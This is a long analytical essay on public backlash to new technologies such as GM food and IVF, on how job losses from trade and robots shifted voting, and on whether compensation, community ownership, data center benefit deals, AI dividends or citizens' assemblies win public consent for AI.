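An unfair split wasn't enough to cause a backlash. Americans were eating the same soya on the same terms, and some 60% of the food in their shops came from biotechnology by the end of 1999. Yet Just Food describes a study by Lynch and Vogel that found little sign of a broad consumer backlash in the United States. Arthur quotes an American official who told British MPs that his country's consumers had "great faith" in their regulators, but who conceded that American shops didn't have to label GM food. Americans may have accepted GM food because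 they trusted their regulators, or because they didn't know they were eating it.

### Did Monsanto's advertising backfire?

In June 1998, Monsanto launched a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. *Counter Spun* (Monbiot, 1998), a hostile column, complained that the company was pretending to want a public debate. One advertisement began by calling food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and said that readers should hear them all.

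The company also used world hunger to argue for biotechnology. Monbiot (1998), in *Monsanto Sells Hunger*, reported that Monsanto's consultants were asking prominent Africans to sign a statement for European newspapers called "Let the Harvest Begin", which described slowing the acceptance of biotechnology as "a luxury our hungry world cannot afford". Halweil (1999), in *The Emperor's New Crops*, reported that Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told his industry in a speech that same month that the world would have to double its food supply without doubling its farmland.

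Some of the people Monsanto proposed to help took offence. Delegates from 19 African countries, in Rome for talks on plant genetic resources, objected to big companies using the image of their poor and hungry to push the technology. In Europe, participants in the focus groups called feeding the poor a laudable aim but saw the message as a manipulative marketing ploy. They asked why, if this was the main benefit, the crops were flooding into Europe, which already produced too much food.

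edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* reports that in November 1998 Greenpeace obtained private polling in which the American firm Greenberg Research told Monsanto of an "on-going collapse of public support". The story has become a standard example of a greater-good campaign that backfired. BioWorld published figures from three dates that allow a rough test of that claim.

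| Poll | Negative view of the term "genetic modification" | Average rise per month since the previous poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1997 | 36% | – |
| May 1998, just before the advertisements | 44% | 1.1 points |
| September 1998, after them | 50% | 1.5 points |

Opinion was already worsening before the campaign began. If it had continued to worsen at the same rate, about 49% would have been negative in September even without the advertisements. The actual figure was one point higher, which could easily be chance. Arthur wrote that opposition to GM food rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it, but he may have combined two questions. In BioWorld's report, 44% is the May figure for the term and 51% is the September figure for people who found GM food unacceptable. Press reports of the leaked results also differ. BioWorld says 38% had found GM food unacceptable a year earlier,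 while FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives 35%.

Other events that summer could explain the extra point. Prince Charles attacked GM food in a newspaper in June, and in August a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. A former Monsanto employee told Reuters Events that the company advertised because the British press was already attacking it.

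Monsanto had aimed the campaign at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society, and Greenberg found growing support for GM food among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite". They may have been responding to Monsanto's other efforts to win them over, but their growing support is hard to reconcile with the idea that the advertisements backfired, since angry readers should have turned against GM food. The finding does fit a populist account, in which support for a technology grew among the elite while it fell among everyone else.

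The campaign therefore probably coincided with the fall in support rather than causing much of it. It still failed, since it didn't slow the fall, and it may have made Monsanto a more obvious target. Shapiro later told a London audience that "we have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*. He blamed the company's arrogance and failure to listen, a criticism that applied to much more than one summer's advertising.

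The leaked memos describe one message that backfired. In Greenberg's focus groups, telling people that British food safety agencies had approved Monsanto's seed reduced support for its products. The message was a reassurance about safety, which the agencies lacked the credibility to give after BSE.

Swiss voters heard a different campaign that June and rejected a ban on genetic engineering by two to one. *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999), by a critic of the industry, gives much of the credit to scientists, who took to the streets with patients' groups and farmers to defend the technology while the companies stayed out of public view. This fits the idea that people distrust a speaker who stands to profit. But the campaigners also talked mainly about health, research and jobs, so their arguments may have mattered more than who made them.

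In Britain, supermarkets had more influence over GM food than voters did. One retailer told Greenberg's interviewers that Monsanto had given the public no choice, and that people heard "Here it is, lump it." By 1999 the big chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and European governments had stopped approving new GM crops.

### A technology that won people over

IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, also frightened people. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund its pioneers, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly on ethical grounds. Critics predicted damaged babies and the manufacture of human beings. In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to a healthy girl conceived through IVF. A Gallup poll the next month found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. More than ten million IVF children have been born since.

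Couples who used IVF chose it and bore most of the cost and physical risk themselves. Nobody lost a job to it, and people who disapproved could avoid it. People could also easily check whether it worked, because within a year or so a couple either had a baby or didn't. The Catholic Church still objects, as do others who believe that discarding an embryo kills a human being. In their view, the couple's gain does harm someone who hasn't agreed to it.

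IVF now has enough users to defend it. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a state law, and several clinics stopped treatment. Within three weeks of the ruling, the state's Republican legislature, which was strongly opposed to abortion, passed a law protecting the clinics.

### What the cases share, and where AI differs

Unfairness seems to turn into backlash mainly when people also distrust whoever is supposed to protect them, or have no easy way out. The croppers, the farm labourers and Europe's shoppers could all say that someone else was gaining at their expense or risk and that nobody had asked them first. American shoppers and the labourers who lived near factory towns could have said the same, but they reacted less strongly. Trust in regulators may have kept Americans calm about GM food, but most Americans don't trust their government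 to regulate AI.

The successful opponents also had a target they could stop. Austrians could vote on a single nuclear plant in a referendum, and British shoppers could pressure a few supermarket chains. Data centers give opponents of AI a similar target. Stopping them may not stop AI, just as Europe's refusal didn't stop GM crops. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* reports that the area planted worldwide doubled in 1998, to 70 million acres. But officials can give up too early. In June 1998 Monbiot quoted Jeff Rooker, a British agriculture minister, as saying of a proposed moratorium that he wasn't sure "we are in the driving seat", but a year later it was in force across the European Union.

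AI differs from GM soya in that people use it and know that they do. Europeans could refuse GM food without noticing any loss, but a ban on AI would take away a tool that many people find useful, so a complete rejection of AI should be less likely. However, IVF's users rarely had reason to fear it, whereas an office worker who likes ChatGPT may still expect it to replace her, as threshing machines replaced farm workers.

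A worker's chances of finding other work may matter more than her opinion of AI companies. Threshing machines caused so much trouble partly because, within a few decades, they removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. AI has done nothing comparable so far. If it did, and spread through many occupations at once, displaced workers might have no equivalent of the factory town to move to. But they could vote, unlike the labourers of 1830, which should make riots less likely and electoral backlash more likely.

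AI's promoters are also unusually frank about the dangers. Monsanto insisted that its soya was safe, and the European focus groups distrusted that kind of certainty. Amodei and Altman admit that AI could do terrible harm, which should spare them this complaint. But people can reasonably ask them, as they had no need to ask Monsanto, why they would build something they believe could be so dangerous.

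## Did earlier job losses from robots and trade turn voters to populists?

Factory workers lost jobs to Chinese imports and industrial robots after 1990. American counties hit hard by these losses moved about one percentage point towards the Republicans, and Europeans at greater risk from robots became more likely to vote for the radical right. Few of these voters seem to have blamed machines, though, so a technology can help populists even if nobody campaigns against it.

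### How researchers connect job losses to votes

Voters often can't tell what influenced them, so researchers compare places instead. They estimate each area's exposure by looking at which industries its people worked in:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth of imports or robots in that industry)

Suppose Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 30% of the American furniture market, and no other imports grow. A town with 20% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 0.2 × 30, or 6 points, while a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.6 points. Researchers then check whether votes changed more in the first town.

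Even if earlier job losses did turn voters to populists, imports may not be the reason. An American housing boom, for instance, could both draw in foreign furniture and create local jobs. Researchers therefore look at Chinese sales in other rich countries. If sales of Chinese furniture also rose sharply in Denmark and Japan, the likely cause is improvement in Chinese factories rather than a change in North Carolina. Researchers count only the part of the increase in American imports that these foreign sales predict.

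This method, known as an instrumental variable, can't rule out every other explanation. Furniture towns might have been drifting to the right anyway, for example because of religion. Researchers try to address this by adjusting for factors such as education, race and past voting.

### How far votes moved

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to Chinese imports, using China's sales to eight other rich countries. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) studied robots and Trump's victory in 2016. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) looked at individual Europeans. The table compares a county or person more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter.

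| Study | Shock | Who and when | Effect of higher exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autor and colleagues | Chinese imports | US counties, 2000–2016 | 1.0 point more for the Republican presidential candidate |
| Frey and colleagues | Robots | US counties, 2012–2016 | 0.9 points more for the Republican presidential candidate |
| Anelli and colleagues | Robots | People in 13 western European countries, 1999–2015 | 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right |

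The estimate for Chinese imports is uncertain, because a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if imports had no effect. Che and colleagues found that trade with China seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008, though they studied an earlier period and used a different method.

Timing also complicates the link to populism. Autor and colleagues found that nearly all of the shift towards the Republicans in these places had happened by 2008, when the party's candidate was John McCain, a supporter of free trade. Most of the shift therefore came before the party had a populist candidate, and Trump's attacks on China can't have caused it.

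The same shock pushed different communities in opposite political directions. By 2016, more exposed districts were 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, mostly in place of moderate Democrats. But in counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, greater exposure made electing a liberal Democrat about 21 points more likely. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data like this raises the risk of a false result. If the pattern is real, job losses make voters less moderate but don't determine whether they move left or right.

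### Did robots elect Trump?

Frey and colleagues estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 if robot use had barely grown in the preceding years. Their own figures show that this result is fragile. Trump still wins with 75% less growth in exposure to robots. With 95% less, he loses the election because he loses Pennsylvania by 0.01 percentage points, or roughly 600 votes out of six million.

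If the estimated effect were slightly smaller, Trump would still have won with fewer robots. Frey and colleagues also made a simpler comparison of counties within the same state, which gave an effect less than half as large. If that estimate is right, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton.

In a related research note, Autor and his co-authors calculated that halving the growth in Chinese imports would also have made Clinton president. Both claims could be true, because Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so many factors that each moved a small share of voters could have decided the election.

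The robot study is also weaker at ruling out American causes. Frey and colleagues tried using robot adoption in Europe, but the estimate became too imprecise to be useful once they adjusted for everything else. Their preferred figure combines American robot adoption with the industries each area had in 1980, so it could include the effect of anything else that happened to those industries between the 2012 and 2016 elections. For example, car makers use many robots, and the Obama administration rescued two of them in 2009. Grateful voters in car-making towns may have been unusually loyal to Obama in 2012 and then returned to their usual voting pattern in 2016.

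### Why Europe's losers moved right

The European study measures exposure differently, because a person's current job can hide the effect of robots. A man who lost a factory job to a robot and now delivers pizzas would appear safe from robots. Anelli and colleagues estimated which jobs someone like him would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly his country was adopting robots.

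The 3.5-point difference is large compared with average support for the radical right in the sample, which was about 5%, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier working paper covering 14 countries, used robot adoption in other countries to rule out local causes and found the same rightward shift.

This is puzzling because workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution, which the left usually offers. Yet left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. Anelli and colleagues suggest that people had stopped believing promises of compensation, partly because governments were short of money after the financial crisis. Stanig told PsyPost he suspected that the decline of labor unions, which once connected factory workers to the left, also played a part.

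People who were more exposed were less satisfied with their government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Something similar may be happening with AI. Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026) describes research by a German and Austrian team on how the belief that AI replaces jobs could erode political trust.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

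In *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three experiments in which she told American workers how automation threatened jobs. They believed her, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. If anger about robots had turned voters to populists, this information should have changed what the workers wanted from politicians.

Workers whose jobs are threatened by machines often blame trade or immigration instead. In *Misattributed Blame?*, the political scientist Nicole Wu used a survey from the 2016 election to show that Americans in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and want less immigration. Diana Mutz, another political scientist, found that Americans blame trade for the loss of factory jobs that economists mostly attribute to automation.

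Two experiments that Anelli and colleagues describe suggest that ignorance of the cause doesn't fully explain this. Di Tella and Rodrik found that people wanted protection from imports even when technology had caused the job losses. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked participants to propose layoffs at a company. Participants chose more immigrants when the company was automating than when it was merely restructuring, although automation is no better a reason to lay off immigrants.

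The voting studies and the experiments can both be right, because a shock can change votes without voters knowing its source. Suppose a welder loses her job when her factory buys robots, and the only new job she can find pays much less. She becomes angry with the government and votes for the candidate who promises the biggest change, who happens to blame immigrants. Learning about automation might not change her vote back, even though automation led to it. Zhang tested whether learning about automation changes people's policy views, not how losing wages affects them.

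Misplaced blame can't be the whole explanation either. Anelli and colleagues still found a link between robots and support for the radical right after adjusting for hostility to immigrants. If robots helped these parties only by increasing that hostility, the link should have disappeared, assuming the surveys measured hostility well. General dissatisfaction with the government probably played a part too.

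Mutz also challenged the economic explanation. She followed about 1,200 Americans from 2012 to 2016 and found that worsening personal finances did little to explain who switched to Trump. Voters' fear that their group was losing status explained more. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data and found a larger role for economic interests.

Even if Mutz is right about personal finances, people may react to what happens around them. By one estimate that Anelli and colleagues cite, each robot eliminates about six jobs in its area, which means that all the industrial robots in the United States in 2015 had replaced about one worker in a hundred. Yet the estimate by Frey and colleagues implies that four years of new robots moved about one vote in a hundred in the average county. If both estimates are right, most of the people who switched hadn't lost a job to those robots. They may have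 reacted to a neighbour losing one or to local shops closing.

Politicians help people decide whom to blame for job losses, but those who blamed robots had little success. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues note in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025) that Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment but failed to win broad support. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which automation and AI did less than offshoring to raise support for candidates who promised to protect workers. Robots may be hard to blame, since few people could name a company that makes them.

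### Did Europe's welfare states soften the reaction?

The economist Dani Rodrik argued in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (2018) that trade became so divisive in the United States partly because the government did little for the people trade hurt. European countries were at least as open to trade, but had more generous unemployment benefits and other protections. Europeans therefore had less reason to turn against trade, and their right-wing populists campaigned mainly against immigration. He also thought promises of compensation were hard to believe, because those who gain from a trade deal have little reason to pay once it is in force.

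Several results suggest that welfare states did not prevent a populist reaction. Studies cited by Autor and colleagues found that imports from low-wage countries raised the far-right vote in France and Germany, and that British regions more exposed to Chinese trade voted more strongly for Brexit. Robot adoption also increased support for the radical right in Europe, despite its welfare benefits. At most, welfare states seem to have changed whom populists attacked. Rodrik could reply that populists would have done even better without welfare states.

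Comparing Europe with the United States can't settle whether benefits affect how voters respond to job losses. Many European countries use proportional representation, which lets a small radical-right party win seats that it would never win in an American election. A better test would compare people equally exposed to robots and trade in European countries with different levels of benefits.

In the United States, areas hit by Chinese imports drew more government transfers but still moved right. The money may have been too little to make up for lost wages, or people may have wanted their jobs back rather than benefits. Autor and colleagues also describe a theory by Gennaioli and Tabellini in which people hurt by trade come to identify less with their class and more with their nation. They then want more protection from imports and less redistribution, so compensation would not address what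 they had come to care about.

### Will AI follow the same pattern?

Early studies of AI and voting disagree, partly because they measure different things. Antoniades and colleagues counted American job advertisements asking for AI skills and estimate that about one more such advertisement per thousand raised the Democratic presidential vote by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024. Democrats lost ground nationally over those years, so this mostly means that they lost less in places with a larger share of these advertisements.

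This finding doesn't contradict the robot studies, because it is about jobs that AI created. Antoniades and colleagues think moderates rewarded Joe Biden's party for a strong local economy and that AI jobs attracted educated people who already leaned left. If moderates reward whichever party is in office, the same boom would have helped Republicans once Trump returned to power.

Such a large effect is hard to believe, given how few jobs were involved. Autor and colleagues used foreign trade to exclude local causes, but Antoniades and colleagues used vacancies in the county itself. A county that was booming for some other reason could have advertised more AI jobs and also kept voting for the Democrats. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for several such reasons, but may have missed others.

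European studies conflict even on whether workers exposed to AI are more likely to support the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that exposed workers in 26 countries are more likely to support the radical right. The second study used surveys that ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its result may reflect who holds these jobs more than how those workers reacted to AI.

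An exposure score also doesn't show whether AI hurts someone. A lawyer who uses AI to take on more clients and a clerk who loses their job to it could have similar scores. *What is Work For?* avoided this problem by asking people in four countries whether they felt threatened. Among workers who care most about status, feeling threatened by AI had no clear relationship with voting for populists.

In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) uses a stronger design, following the same Britons from 2017 to 2024 to see whether their views change as AI threatens their occupations. Antoniades and colleagues summarise his work as suggesting that young people may, if anything, turn left.

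People could place blame for job losses more accurately with AI than they did with robots. Many have heard of Sam Altman, and he and Dario Amodei have publicly predicted that their products will eliminate jobs. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI may also have used it at her own desk, so she can easily identify the cause. Some voters already want to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI. The New Republic reports that such a tax was a key theme in a poll of 2,511 working-class voters commissioned by Working Families Power, a group allied with a left-wing party.

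AI is a well-known culprit, but foreign competition may still be easier to blame, since people in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. A master's thesis, *AI, Political Opinion, and Behavior*, found that European workers who lose from AI want both more redistribution and less immigration, but that only their views on immigration affected their votes. If this continues, AI could help populists who rarely mention it, and polls with questions only about AI would not show the connection.

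AI also puts different people at risk than robots and trade did. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found in *The political geography of AI exposure* that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, which they attribute to the kinds of jobs people do there. Educated city dwellers who lose work to AI may turn to left-wing populists such as Bernie Sanders, much as the import shock seems to have helped liberal Democrats in some counties and conservative Republicans in others.

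They may also be harder to organise than factory workers. When a furniture plant closes, the whole town knows. If a hundred firms in a large city each hire two fewer graduates, the same number of people may be out of work, but most of them will never meet.

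## Would sharing the gains or the decisions win consent?

If people oppose AI because they think its burdens and benefits are shared unfairly, fairer terms should win some of them over. Nobody has tested this properly for AI as a whole. The closest evidence comes from nuclear waste sites, wind farms and data centers, where offers of money have often failed to win consent and sometimes made people less willing to accept the project.

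### A Swiss village and its nuclear waste

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,000 people near a proposed underground store for nuclear waste. At first, 50.8% said they would accept the store. When the same people were told that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that a second survey of 206 residents found a smaller fall, from 41.0% to 27.4%, and that the size of the offer made no difference.

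Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that payment displaced civic duty. Suppose a villager thinks living near the nuclear waste store is as bad as losing 10,000 francs a year, but accepting it out of civic duty is worth 12,000 francs to her. She says yes. If she is then offered 5,000 francs, she sees accepting as a sale rather than a duty, and she says no because the payment is less than the 10,000 francs she would need.

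On this account, a large enough payment should win her back, but when the researchers raised their offers to people who had refused, only one person changed their mind. So people probably weren't holding out for a better price either. Few respondents thought a generous offer meant the store was more dangerous, so that probably doesn't explain the refusals.

The survey had limits. Everyone heard the unpaid version first, so some may have felt insulted by an offer of money for something they had just agreed to do for free. The payments were also hypothetical, and when the village received a real offer, it accepted.

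| Who decided | What they were offered | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Villagers, in the survey | Nothing | 50.8% |
| The same villagers | A yearly payment to each resident | 24.6% |
| Villagers, voting on whether to host the operating company | 3.5 million francs a year for the village | 63% |
| Voters in the whole canton, 1995 | Free electricity worth about 3.5 million francs a year | 47.5% |

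The village's money was roughly 1,750 francs a year per resident, while the canton's free electricity was worth about 100 francs a head. The canton's voters had the final say and rejected the radioactive waste store. In 2002 they rejected a more limited test tunnel by a larger margin, with 57.5% against, although the village was again in favour, according to NEI Magazine. The terms come from Année Politique Suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*, and the votes from *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*.

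Offering money therefore doesn't always make people less willing to consent. The real payment went to the village as a whole, under an agreement that residents voted on, so it may have seemed less like a bribe than cash for each person would have. Or the villagers may have been willing anyway, and the payment made no difference.

Half the village would have accepted nuclear waste without payment for the country's sake, so an appeal to the common good can work. These people knew that they and their canton would vote on the plan, and people agree to a sacrifice more easily when they can refuse it. Trust in the procedure is therefore a likely explanation, but it is unproven because the study had no comparison village without a vote. The repository also served a public need, since Switzerland already had the waste and had to put it somewhere. A resident asked to live beside an Amazon data center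 has less reason to feel a duty to accept it.

Where people distrust the authorities, payment seems to do little to win consent. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Offering yearly compensation didn't significantly reduce opposition, which depended more on people's fears for future generations and their trust in the Department of Energy. The researchers suggested strict federal standards and local control over how the site was run.

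Some of the evidence is encouraging. In a 2022 randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the prospect of a waste store nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power, but economic incentives reduced this effect. According to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, most Swiss people now accept their country's newer plan for a deep waste store, and 71% agree that the host region should get a reward "as long as it is not excessive". Since Wellenberg, Switzerland has removed the cantons' power to veto such sites, so this acceptance can't come from a local right to refuse.

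### Owning the turbines

Wind farms are a closer match to data centers than nuclear waste is, because private companies usually build them and neighbours mostly complain about noise, views and property values. In *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (2010), Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared attitudes on Gigha, a Scottish island whose residents owned their turbines, with attitudes on nearby Kintyre, where companies owned them. They reported that people on Gigha were more positive, though most people in both places were fairly favourable to wind power. The islanders had also recently bought the whole island from its landlord, which may have made them unusually fond of anything the community owned.

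To create local owners, Denmark required wind developers from 2009 to offer at least 20% of a new project's shares to people living nearby. In *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines*, Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020) found that this and other compensation schemes had done little to win acceptance, and that some residents saw them as bribery. Denmark dropped the share offer in 2020 and replaced it with yearly payments to the closest neighbours.

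Gigha's residents chose to put up their turbines and then ran them, while the Danes could only buy a minority stake in a project someone else had planned. Shares also cost money, so a retired couple with no savings would hear the turbines as clearly as a richer neighbour but could not afford to invest.

The evidence on consultation is somewhat more encouraging. In *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (2018), Jeremy Firestone and his colleagues used a survey of about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a turbine. People were more positive about the turbines if they thought the developer had been open and the community could influence the outcome. But liking a wind farm may lead neighbours to remember its planning more kindly. The survey also covered only projects that were built, so it left out places where consultation ended in refusal.

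### What data center developers offered

The largest shift in support for data centers in any of these polls came from changing the power source, which neither pays anyone nor gives anyone a vote. Blue Rose Research asked people about an AI data center near their community. If it ran mainly on clean energy, 53% supported it and 28% opposed it. If it ran mainly on fossil fuels, 31% supported it and 47% opposed it. Clean power raised support from 21% to 56% among Harris voters and from 41% to 50% among Trump voters.

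This is good evidence that opposition depends on the project's terms, but weaker evidence about fairness, since people may simply want cleaner air. The question also didn't mention how clean power would affect people's bills.

Companies have concentrated on electricity bills. On January 13, 2026, Microsoft announced a "community-first" plan, promising to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of the infrastructure its data centers need, to refuse local tax breaks, and to replenish more water than it uses, according to tED magazine's *Microsoft Launches “Community First” AI Infrastructure Plan*. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* describes the plan as an attempt to quell local opposition, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Microsoft would do this.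 If Microsoft keeps its word, the plan should stop its data centers from raising neighbours' bills, but it won't lower them.

Voters say such promises would matter to them. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey in which three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive of data centers if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October poll in which commitments to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage softened support for statewide moratoriums. However, people who become "more supportive" can still be opposed, and both polls asked about hypothetical commitments, which real developers may not keep.

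Other developers have offered cash. In June 2026, NorthPoint Development wrote to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, promising each $10,000 if officials approved the first of up to 15 data center buildings on a 1,300-acre site. About 4,500 households would qualify, at a cost of $45 million, and NorthPoint promised another $120 million over 15 years for the police and other local needs. TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) reports that the typical household there earns about $60,000 a year, so the payment would be substantial, but many residents still called it a bribe.

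The timing can't have helped, since the township had rejected the project the previous November and NorthPoint was challenging that decision in court when it made the offer. Residents also noticed that everyone would get the same amount, however much they stood to lose. If a $250,000 house beside the site lost a tenth of its value, its owner would be $15,000 down even after the payment, while a household several miles away might lose nothing and keep the full $10,000. Ed Parks, who lives next to the site, accused the company of trying to "drive a wedge" between the two groups.

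A national poll suggests that Hazle isn't unusual. In October, Heatmap Pro asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time payment would persuade them to accept a data center nearby. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority would refuse any amount, and that the median among those who named a price was around $10,000. On those figures, fewer than a quarter of voters would accept NorthPoint's offer.

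Heatmap didn't first ask who would accept a data center without payment, so its result can't show whether the money put people off. People also lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical payment. Still, the result seems odd given the earlier finding that adding $10 to the monthly bill halved support for a local data center. Many people seem to care more about avoiding a small cost than receiving a large payment. Perhaps they see a higher bill as a harm and a cheque as an attempt to buy them.

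Late in the campaign, on October 21, Donald Trump wrote that companies should pay communities a "dividend" if they wanted data centers to be popular. His party then lost badly, and Heatmap News concludes that the proposal appears to have backfired. The loss is weak evidence for that, because the proposal came only two weeks before the end of an election that turned on many other issues.

### Did opposition fall?

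National opposition rose after Microsoft's pledge. Rasley's *Data Centers* reports a summer 2026 Rasmussen survey in which 52% would oppose a data center in their community. By late November the figure was 57%, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Between the two surveys, Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026) described a poll in which support collapsed in every demographic group.

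These trends don't prove that the pledges failed. Most people probably never heard of them, other companies hadn't made the same promises, and campaigns were spending heavily on ads about data centers. A fair test would compare towns where a company had signed a binding promise to cover all grid costs with similar towns where it hadn't.

In September, supervisors in Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, voted two to zero for a data center in a 16-building complex. WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026) reports that they did so despite opposition. The data center comes with a $14 million community benefits agreement, a contract that sets out what a developer will give the area. The money may have won over the supervisors, but their two votes are little evidence of what residents thought.

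Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, describes how developers use gifts, from cash to an animal shelter, to get into communities. A town can at least enforce an agreement like the one in Middlesex. But Howell (2026), in *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*, found that some people in Illinois saw such agreements as a way to build trust, while others dismissed them as empty promises.

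The doubters have a point when deals are secret. People can't have an informed debate about a deal when they don't know what is on offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026). The same organisation analysed eight signed deals in *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) so that councils could negotiate with better information. Even if a secret deal shared the gains generously, residents would have no say in what to ask for. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned nondisclosure agreements between local governments and data center developers.

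### Sharing AI's gains across a country

A deal with one town doesn't help a bookkeeper in another who loses her job to AI. Proposals to help her include retraining, taxes on companies that automate, a guaranteed income, and a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* argues that British progressives should aim to redistribute AI's gains and protect workers instead of resisting the technology, because Britain needs those gains.

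Support varies a lot between these proposals, and several of the polls are old.

| Proposal | Poll | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining workers | Magistro and colleagues, US and Canada, 2023 | Average of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Guaranteed income if machines can do most human jobs | Pew, US, 2017 | 60% |
| Basic income for workers displaced by AI | Gallup and Northeastern University, US, 2017 | 48% |
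| $1,000 a month for every adult | Pew, US, 2020 | 45% |
| Transfer of stock in AI companies, linked to Bernie Sanders | Verasight, US, 2026 | 48% of Republicans |

Taxing AI seems less popular than retraining, which was one of the two favourite policies in the survey by Borwein and colleagues. Retraining may be popular because the question doesn't mention who would pay for it.

Republican support for transferring stock is surprising, because Gallup and Northeastern found that only 28% of Republicans backed a basic income. Some people who dislike welfare may see a shareholding as property. Alaska's experience fits this. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services.

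An AI dividend would need an enormous fund to match Alaska's, which usually pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year. A national fund that held $500 billion of shares and paid out 4% a year would have $20 billion to divide among about 340 million Americans, or $59 each. Paying everyone $1,000 at the same rate would take a fund of $8.5 trillion, and even that would not feel like compensation to a worker who had lost a $50,000 salary.

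None of these polls measured whether the policy would make people accept AI. Someone could want a share of the profits and still vote against the data center, or support retraining because she expects heavy job losses. People may also doubt that the winners will pay, as Rodrik argued about trade. To test whether sharing the gains wins consent, researchers would have to tell a random half of their sample that a dividend had already become law, then ask both halves about AI itself.

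### Citizens' assemblies

Governments and companies have also tried sharing decisions. In a citizens' assembly or jury, organisers choose people at random, usually adjusting the selection so the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and make recommendations.

Some of these groups have had a modest influence on AI. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator helped run two juries of 18 people each, which considered when people should get an explanation of an AI decision. The jurors thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation in medicine, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator's guidance the following year told organisations to take that context into account.

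In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The process took place online and did not include the days of discussion that a citizens' assembly holds. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its main model, Claude.

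Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents in early 2024 to advise on the European Union's approach to AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's main AI law, so the panel could influence only what came afterwards.

All of these groups advised on how to use or govern AI, but none could decide whether a company built something, so they can't show whether real power over AI would win consent. And 60 people can't consent on behalf of a country that has never heard of them. Ireland avoided this problem on abortion by holding a referendum after its citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change. A town could do the same with a data center, but the developer would have to accept that voters might reject it.

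### Paying people or giving them the tools

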